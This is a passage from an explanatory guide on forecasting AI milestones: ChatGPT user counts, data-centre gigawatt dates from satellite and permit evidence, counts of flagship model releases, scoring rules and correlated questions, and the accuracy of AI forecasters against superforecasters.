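| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT |

The May and 29 July entries come from PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which relays a report by The Information based on company data. The 31 July figure also covered the programming tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The August announcement was the first formal confirmation for ChatGPT itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The last figure is from ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей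 ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

At the growth rate between October and February, about 0.08% a day, ChatGPT would have reached a billion users in early July, a forecast about a month too early. Interpolating between the February and September figures gives an even less accurate date of 16 May, although The Information's report shows that ChatGPT was still short of a billion on 29 July.

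The error came from uneven growth. Between early August and 29 September, weekly users rose by about 0.34% a day, four times the winter rate. Growth may have sped up because OpenAI had just lifted message limits on text conversations for free accounts, or because people were returning to school and work after the summer holidays, but there is little evidence for either explanation. The two figures were also 214 days apart, four times the gap between Anthropic's, and the random-walk formula gives a wider range for a longer gap. One report that a company has *not* reached a milestone can narrow the range more than a better curve can.

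### Forecasting the announcement

When a contract pays only if the company announces the milestone, the weekly chances of a crossing and of an announcement after it combine as

P(announced by week D) = Σ P(crossed in week x) × P(announced by week D, given a crossing in week x)

where the sum runs over every week x up to D. Suppose a crossing is certain within four weeks and equally likely in each, and that a company which has crossed has a 30% chance of announcing it in any week, including the week it crosses. A crossing in the first week leaves four chances to announce, so the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. For later weeks it is 66%, 51% and 30%. The average is 56%, well below the 100% chance of a crossing.

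Under the model above, the chance that Anthropic's run rate had passed $20 billion by 31 March was over 99%. But a contract that required an official number could not have resolved until 6 April, unless Anthropic published another figure in between.

A company's silence about a milestone is evidence that it hasn't passed it, just as the absence of a leak is evidence against an upcoming model release. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company passed a milestone three weeks ago and a 50% chance that it hasn't passed it yet. If a company that had passed the milestone would have a 30% chance of announcing it each week, three weeks of silence lower the first probability to 26%. This reasoning works well for milestones that the company wants to publicize. It works less well for revenue before a share offering, when lawyers restrict what executives may say.

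A company can also announce a looser milestone first. OpenAI published its user figure for all products two days after the press reported that ChatGPT had fewer than a billion weekly users. A contract on "one billion users" that didn't specify a product or a period might have settled on 31 July, or been settled using the monthly figure from May.

### How images and permits become a date

Large data centres are easier to observe than revenue because their cooling equipment stands outdoors. Forecasters in 2026 wanted to know which AI data centre would be the first to reach one gigawatt, enough electricity for around a million American homes. This capacity can be measured as IT power, which is what the computing hardware can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets facility power at 1.2 times IT power for operators such as Google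 and Amazon and 1.4 times for others, unless there is better evidence for a site.

Epoch AI works out a site's capacity over time from several kinds of evidence:

- Satellite images show when a company clears land, finishes a roof and installs cooling units and generators.
- Air-quality permits give the number and size of the generators a company plans to run. Epoch AI treats these as plans, which can go out of date.
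- The number and size of the cooling units give an estimate of IT power. Where the number of chips is known, Epoch AI instead multiplies it by the power each chip's server draws and by 1.14 for other computing equipment, which is more reliable.
- A building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is complete. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of it.

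Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, illustrates the chip method. The filing for SpaceX's share offering puts the first group of chips there at 210 megawatts, and 210 × 1.14 gives the 239 megawatts of IT power in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Later groups raised this to 490 megawatts by 6 April 2026 and 946 by 15 June. The power supply provides a cross-check. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted about 59 gas turbines near the site in mid-May, with a capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts, which agrees with 946 megawatts of IT power times 1.4.

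Permits and construction news are weaker signs. Mississippi issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators at the site that supplies Colossus 2, but SpaceXAI had installed none of them by Cleanview's count. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building there, but The Information pointed out that this only meant the structural frame was up.

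Epoch AI used a rule of thumb to date the first gigawatt of IT power in its data. At New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, the roofs of two buildings were almost complete on 23 December 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* allows one month to finish them, five months to start operating, and four more because an image from June still showed unfinished cooling equipment. This gives 19 October 2026, when the site's estimated IT power rises from 910 to 1,037 megawatts. The actual date could easily be a month or two earlier or later.

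The capacity is uncertain as well. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, their logarithm has a standard deviation of ln(1.4) / 1.28, or 0.26. In September, Colossus 2 had the largest estimate, 946 megawatts, and the chance that its true capacity was above a gigawatt was about 42%. For New Carlisle, estimated at 910 megawatts, the chance was 36%. Even with an estimate of 1,037 megawatts, the chance is 55%. The estimates for Colossus 2 are probably more accurate than this error range implies because they rest partly on chip counts. A contract that settles on Epoch AI's published number avoids the uncertainty about true capacity, but the forecaster then has to predict Epoch AI's estimate.

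Trackers can disagree about which site reaches a gigawatt first. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI put New Carlisle first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### How far planned dates slipped

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected when five sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. Its later data allow a comparison, with IT power converted at the ratios above and delays counted from the middle of the projected month:

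| Site | Projected | Reached in later data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Between 9 February and 23 March | 1 to 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June | 2 to 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by late November | Over 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by late November | Over 6 months |
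| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1 November | 3 to 4 months |

All five sites were late, with a median delay of about three and a half months. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville borderline, and in April 2026 it removed several buildings from its definition of Prometheus, so part of those two delays depends on definitions. Counting from the forecast date of 4 November, the three sites that reached the milestone took 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as projected, and the other two have already taken more than twice as long.

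When a planned date is six months away, a forecaster could therefore start with a median of nine or ten months and a long upper tail. Five sites are weak evidence for this estimate, especially since they competed for the same turbines, chips and electricians in the same year. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), from the industry research group Uptime Intelligence, could provide broader evidence. It compares the progress of more than 350 announced projects with their initial plans.

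Companies' own dates were no more accurate. Musk wrote on 17 January that Colossus 2, the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", was operational and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. By Epoch AI's figures, the site passed a gigawatt of facility power three to five months after the post, and on 15 June it was still below 1.5 gigawatts. The Information had reported that Abilene would reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. On 1 November it had about 1.15 gigawatts of facility power.

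Revised dates were more accurate. On 22 April, after an Oracle post implied that much less of Abilene was running than Epoch AI had thought, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records the final increase on 1 November, but this list is generated automatically from its data, so the entry may repeat the revised estimate rather than report a new observation.

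The Oracle post also led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of Abilene's current capacity from 0.6 gigawatts to 0.3. The lower figure appears in *OpenAI Stargate*, the corrected version of its report on the sites. A forecast based on the earlier figure would have started with twice the corrected capacity.

Some steps happen early. In August, Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 showed no further increase before February 2027. In September, Morales (2026) reported the company's plan in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, and by late November Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, more than New Carlisle. A forecast of which site would be largest at the end of the year should have given some probability to such a jump, even though most planned dates slip.

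## Combining the evidence into a range and scoring it

A forecaster has to combine base rates, signs, pauses and scenarios into one forecast. For example, a forecaster might be asked on 3 December 2026 how many new flagship models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will release in the 60 days from 4 December to 1 February.

### The rule and the base rates

A forecast needs a rule for what counts as a "flagship" because companies use the word loosely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called that model "our new flagship model", but the company has since put its Fable line above Opus. OpenAI's Sol was the top model of the GPT-5.6 generation, but in the GPT-6 generation it ranks below Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* recommends for the most demanding projects.

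For this forecast, a model counts if anyone willing to pay can use it and the company offers it as one of its best for the hardest work. Several models from one company on the same day count once. Cheaper lines such as Claude Haiku or GPT-6 Sol don't count, and neither do restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5.2. The 360 days up to 3 December give these base rates:

| Laboratory | Flagships from 9 December 2025 to 3 December 2026 | Count | Per 60 days |
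|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 | 1.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 18 | 3.00 |

Which models to count is debatable. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out when Anthropic already had a stronger Fable model, and leaving them out lowers the total rate to 2.7. The list excludes Gemini 4 Neon, although TecAdmin reports that Google pitches it as near Carbon in quality. Adding it raises the total rate to 3.2.

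### From a rate to a range

**Poisson.** With a mean of 3, a Poisson distribution has its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 1, 3 and 5 releases.

Eighteen releases in 360 days are too few to estimate the release rate precisely, and that uncertainty alone raises the variance of a 60-day count to 1 + 60/360, or 1.17, times the mean. Companies also change how often they launch, so this forecast sets the variance at 1.5 times the mean. That figure is a judgement, and the past year's releases are evidence against it, because each of the six 60-day blocks had between two and four flagships, which is more even than a Poisson process usually produces. But six blocks are a small sample, and the rule for what counts was written with the list of releases in view, which can make releases look more regular than they were.

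The negative binomial distribution described earlier has p = 1/1.5 = 2/3 for this ratio, and its r is twice the mean. Because the three laboratories share p, their r values can be added, giving 2.33 (OpenAI) + 2.67 (Anthropic) + 1 (Google) = 6. The 90th percentile rises from 5 to 6.

OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). The company says that it generally retires models two generations back and that this frees computing power for newer ones. The notice is weak evidence of a coming launch, because OpenAI would have retired the model under that rule after GPT-6.2 in any case. Suppose the chance of such a notice is 60% if another flagship is coming by 1 February and 50% if not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises the chance of at least one OpenAI flagship from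 61% to 65%. The expected count that gives this probability is 1.3, up from 1.17, and the percentiles don't change.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, described earlier, doesn't affect this forecast, because a model that would have started training in November could hardly have come out by 1 February. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a new 14-day wait, which also doesn't affect the forecast because it limits the use of new models to build their successors.

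Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models matters to the forecast. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic may therefore have a model it could release soon after lifting the pause.

The forecast assumes a 70% chance that the pause lasts until 1 February, in which case Anthropic's count is zero. The 70% is a guess, since Anthropic has given no end date. In the remaining 30% of cases, Anthropic releases flagships at its usual rate for half the period, an average of 0.67. Its expected count therefore falls from 1.33 to 0.2, and the percentiles for the three laboratories' combined count fall to 0, 2 and 4.

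The last step adds a scenario in which OpenAI and Google double their release rates. UNN reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The scenario gets a 20% chance because the finding is about a different company and faster improvement doesn't have to mean more releases. On its own, the scenario would put the percentiles at 1, 3 and 7. Mixed with the main forecast, it raises the 90th percentile from 4 to 5.

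| After this step | Mean | 10th | 50th | 90th | Chance of none | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson base rate | 3.0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5% | 8% |
| Overdispersion | 3.0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9% | 12% |
| Sign from OpenAI | 3.1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| Anthropic's pause | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 4% |
| Change of pace | 2.4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 17% | 8% |

The final forecast is a median of 2 with a range of 0 to 5. The pause changed the forecast far more than the choice of distribution or the sign did, so an hour finding out how long the pause will last is more useful than an hour refining the statistics.

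The lower end of the range is the weakest part because the count models ignore the time since the last release. OpenAI's flagships have come at regular intervals: 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. On 1 February, 76 days will have passed since GPT-6.2 Astra. A gamma model fitted to the six gaps gives a 14% chance that OpenAI releases nothing by then, while the forecast above gives 35%. Using the 14% would cut the chance of no release by any of the three companies from 17% to about 7% and move the 10th percentile to 1. Six gaps are too few to rely on the gamma model alone. Averaging the 17% and 7% gives 12%, which barely keeps the 10th percentile at 0.

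### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The last step averaged probabilities. For two distributions with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1,

F(k) = w₁F₁(k) + w₂F₂(k)

where F(k) is the probability of at most k releases. The alternative is to average the quantiles:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p)

where Q(p) is the value at percentile p. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 0.2, 2.2 and 4.6 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the release count, a slightly narrower range than 0 to 5.

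Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities give more different results when the forecasts disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects a company to launch a model around 23 December and another expects 22 January, each with a standard deviation of 5 days. Averaging the quantiles gives a bell curve centred on 7 January, with an 80% range from 1 to 13 January, dates that both forecasters consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and an 80% range from 19 December to 26 January.

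The variance of a mixture shows where the extra width comes from:

σ² = w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₁w₂(μ₁ − μ₂)²

For the release forecast, the main scenario has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 3.1, and the faster one has a mean of 3.8 and a variance of 5.8. The weighted average of the variances is 3.6. The gap between the means adds 0.16 × 1.8², or 0.5, for a total of about 4.2. The mixture's variance is larger than the average variance of its parts because it includes uncertainty about which scenario is true, but it can still be smaller than the variance of the widest part, as it is here.

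Averaging probabilities suits mutually exclusive scenarios, such as a pause that lasts and one that ends. Averaging quantiles suits forecasters who have the same evidence and differ only by small estimation errors. Averaging these forecasters' probabilities would treat their errors as uncertainty about the world, making the combined ranges too wide if each forecaster's ranges are already well calibrated.

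Metaculus averages probabilities when it combines numeric forecasts from a team, and takes the median for yes-or-no questions. In its early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, the top bot scored −4.51 against a team of professional forecasters, while teams of 2 to 10 top bots scored around −2, where zero means equal accuracy. Larger teams, which brought in weaker bots, did worse, which suggests choosing a few good forecasters over many mediocre ones. The results for small teams were too noisy to show whether four bots are better than eight.

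### Three scores for one range

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. All three rules below are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome y:

log score = ln P(y)

Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. An outcome to which the forecaster gave no probability scores minus infinity.

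The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. For a count it is

CRPS = Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

where the sum runs over every k from 0 upward and the bracket is 1 if the outcome is at most k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that names one number with certainty it equals the absolute error.

The weighted interval score needs only a median m and some ranges. Bracher and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for epidemic forecasts, which teams often publish as a list of quantiles. A central range from l to u that should miss with probability α gets

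IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

With K ranges, the total is

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS) / (K + ½)

Lower is better again. With many ranges, the result approaches the CRPS.

If four flagships come out, the log score is ln 0.099, or −2.31, because the final forecast gave that outcome a probability of 9.9%. The cumulative probabilities for 0 to 3 releases are 0.172, 0.405, 0.611 and 0.761. Their squares add up to 1.15, and the squared shortfalls from 1 at 4 or more releases add 0.03, for a CRPS of 1.17. The weighted interval score uses the median of 2 and the 80% range of 0 to 5, with α = 0.2. The outcome is inside the range, so the interval score is the range's width, 5. The median is 2 releases below the outcome, so the weighted interval score is (½ × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 1.5 = 1.00.

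The table compares this forecast with the plain Poisson forecast from the first step, for two possible outcomes:

| | One release: Poisson | One release: final | Four releases: Poisson | Four releases: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.90 | −1.46 | −1.78 | −2.31 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Weighted interval score (lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

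In each case the same forecast wins on all three scores, but which forecast wins depends on the outcome. On the log score, the final forecast beats the Poisson only if the count is 0, 1 or at least 8, which has a 43% probability under the final forecast. Even if the final forecast's distribution were exactly right, it would therefore lose to the cruder Poisson on this question more often than not, and would score better overall only across many questions.

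The scoring rules differ most on surprising outcomes. Seven releases is two above the top of the final range, which adds 2 × 10 to IS and raises the weighted interval score to 3.33. A forecaster who gave seven a probability of one in a million would get a log score of −13.8, enough to cancel the gains from dozens of good forecasts. This is why it is practical to keep some probability in the tails of a count.

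### Coverage and questions that share an outcome

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome. Good 80% ranges should have about 80% coverage, but count forecasts usually exceed it because a range has to end on a whole number. In the final forecast, for example, the range of 0 to 5 has a 92% chance of containing the outcome. Forecasters checking coverage on counts should compare it with the average probability inside their stated ranges, not with 80%.

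Coverage also doesn't measure whether ranges are needlessly wide. A forecaster who gives "0 to 1,000" every time gets 100% coverage, but the scores above penalize that width.

Coverage is hard to judge from a small sample. If a forecaster gives 20 independent ranges with a true coverage of 80%, anywhere from 13 to 19 of them would normally contain the outcome. A forecaster with a true coverage of 65% would also get 13 on average.

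Forecasts of AI releases are rarely independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts. Someone who forecasts the next 60 days every week makes 52 forecasts in a year, but a year contains only six separate 60-day periods. Neighbouring windows share 53 of their 60 days, so if releases come at random, the numbers of releases in them have a correlation of 0.88. The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September fell inside eight or nine consecutive windows, so a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong in all of them for the same reason.

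ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuously updated test of AI forecasting systems, has the same kind of overlap. Each question drawn from a data series has eight resolution dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so all eight answers come from the same series.

Different questions can also depend on one event. Astra's launch settled whether OpenAI would release a flagship by the end of September, whether any model would pass 165 on Epoch AI's index by then, and whether one would pass 60% on ARC-AGI-3. If n questions have an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

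n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

Scoring many questions that depend on the same outcome also rewards gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who forecasts American politics in 2025. The presidential election in between has even odds, and the forecaster picks a winner and bases every forecast on that pick. Half the time, this forecaster tops the ranking. The same strategy works for questions about AI companies. Suppose 20 questions all depend on whether Anthropic's pause lasts until February, and the true chance is 70%. Seven times out of ten, a forecaster who answers 99% to all of them gets a better Brier score than one who answers 70%. Grouping such questions and counting each group once removes most of the advantage.

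### Judgement against models

Few forecasters publish a record that separates modelling from judgment. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective*, a blogger's account of three months in a 2023 Metaculus tournament, makes this separation. Scores there are relative to the community's median forecast, so zero means matching the median.

| Questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Modelled statistically | +0.09 |
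| Answered by gut feeling | −0.06 |
| Yes-or-no questions | −0.026 |
| Continuous questions | −0.073 |

The sample is small. The blogger's totals imply about 38 yes-or-no questions and 12 continuous ones. The comparison of modelled and unmodelled questions covers only the yes-or-no questions, and the averages imply that only about nine of those had a model. One of the nine, on the winner of a Tour de France stage, scored +0.246 and accounts for nearly a third of the total gain. More than a third of the loss comes from one question, on which the blogger gave a 9% chance to a replication attempt on LK-99, a claimed superconductor, and a laboratory tried it almost at once.

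The forecaster also chose which questions to model, and probably chose those that suited a model. So the record is weak evidence that modelling improves scores, although the modelled forecasts never did worse than the crowd.

The misses are more instructive than the average scores. The blogger learned from LK-99 that "it takes just one" laboratory to make an event happen. The same reasoning applies to questions about whether any company will release a model, because each company's small chance adds to the total. Another forecast, of the season's storm energy, relied on past averages, left out expert forecasts that were free to read, and scored −0.349. A current forecast from someone with better information, such as a company's own announcement of a launch date, is a better guide than a base rate.

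The blogger wrote that the forecasts on continuous questions were far too aggressive and often treated plausible outcomes as impossible. The same mistake in the release forecast would have been to keep the Poisson range of 1 to 5 and rule out zero.

### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems can now do much of this work, from collecting base rates to stating a distribution. On the evidence so far, the best are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions researchers have tested.

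ForecastBench consists of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers. The questions come from forecasting platforms and from data series, including stock prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. One template is used to ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting tournaments, were clearly more accurate than the best AI model.

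The gap between AI models and superforecasters had almost closed by July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. Comparing the leading system, from Cassi AI, with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same comparison for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value means the comparison found no clear difference, but a real human lead is still possible, especially over the systems with values near 0.15. In preliminary results on only the questions drawn from data series, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

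The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems, and says this method grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles.

Metaculus had people and bots answer the same questions in the same months, which makes the comparison fairer. Its 2026 tournament compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions about events between January and May. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals' lead could be due to chance. The bots had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025.

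The professionals had a clearer lead as individuals, with nine of the ten ranking above every bot. The bot team did better than its members largely because combining forecasts cancels some of their errors. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and led on numeric ones (+3.47). The numeric result is relevant to count forecasts, but it rests on 21 questions, and Metaculus warns against giving it much weight.

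Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reaches a similar conclusion, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. It reports that one bot took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. At that price, a forecaster could get a new estimate each week for every deadline on a ladder.

None of these results measures accuracy on AI-release questions specifically. Artificial intelligence was one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, where a typical question asked whether OpenAI would file for a share offering by mid-March, but Metaculus reports no scores by category. ForecastBench draws on platforms that host release questions but also gives no separate result for them. Its data series, such as monthly protests, resemble uneven counts of AI releases more than elections do, but they have far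 longer histories than AI releases do. The blogger's questions were about 2023 events such as cycling and storms.

The results may carry over imperfectly. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have in the past beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, so skill at general questions may not be enough. A forecaster who adds an AI system's answer to a pool should also check whether the answer quotes a market price, because a price already in the pool would then be counted twice.

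### Tests on past questions

Giving an AI forecaster old questions about releases and asking it to pretend that it doesn't know the answers would be a quicker way to evaluate it, but Paleka and colleagues argue that such back-tests leak information in several ways.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 builds a test from questions that have already resolved, and one of them asks whether Anthropic will release a successor to Claude 4 before 2028. The question could have resolved early only if the answer was "yes", so a system given the date of the test can answer it without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. Questions based on news articles have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Even weak classifiers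 correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set.

Search engines leak too. Paleka and colleagues looked for "Wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's virology institute still featured prominently. An equivalent search for "Gemini Argon" could return an old page whose sidebar links to the launch. And a model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when a prompt told it that its knowledge ended that month, although its official cutoff was October. (It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed the visit.)

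These objections apply fully to any claim that an AI system "would have predicted" the releases of 2025 and 2026. They don't apply to ForecastBench or the Metaculus tournament, because the questions there were still open when the systems answered. A live test on questions that resolve within 60 days takes only two months, but a single test provides few independent outcomes.
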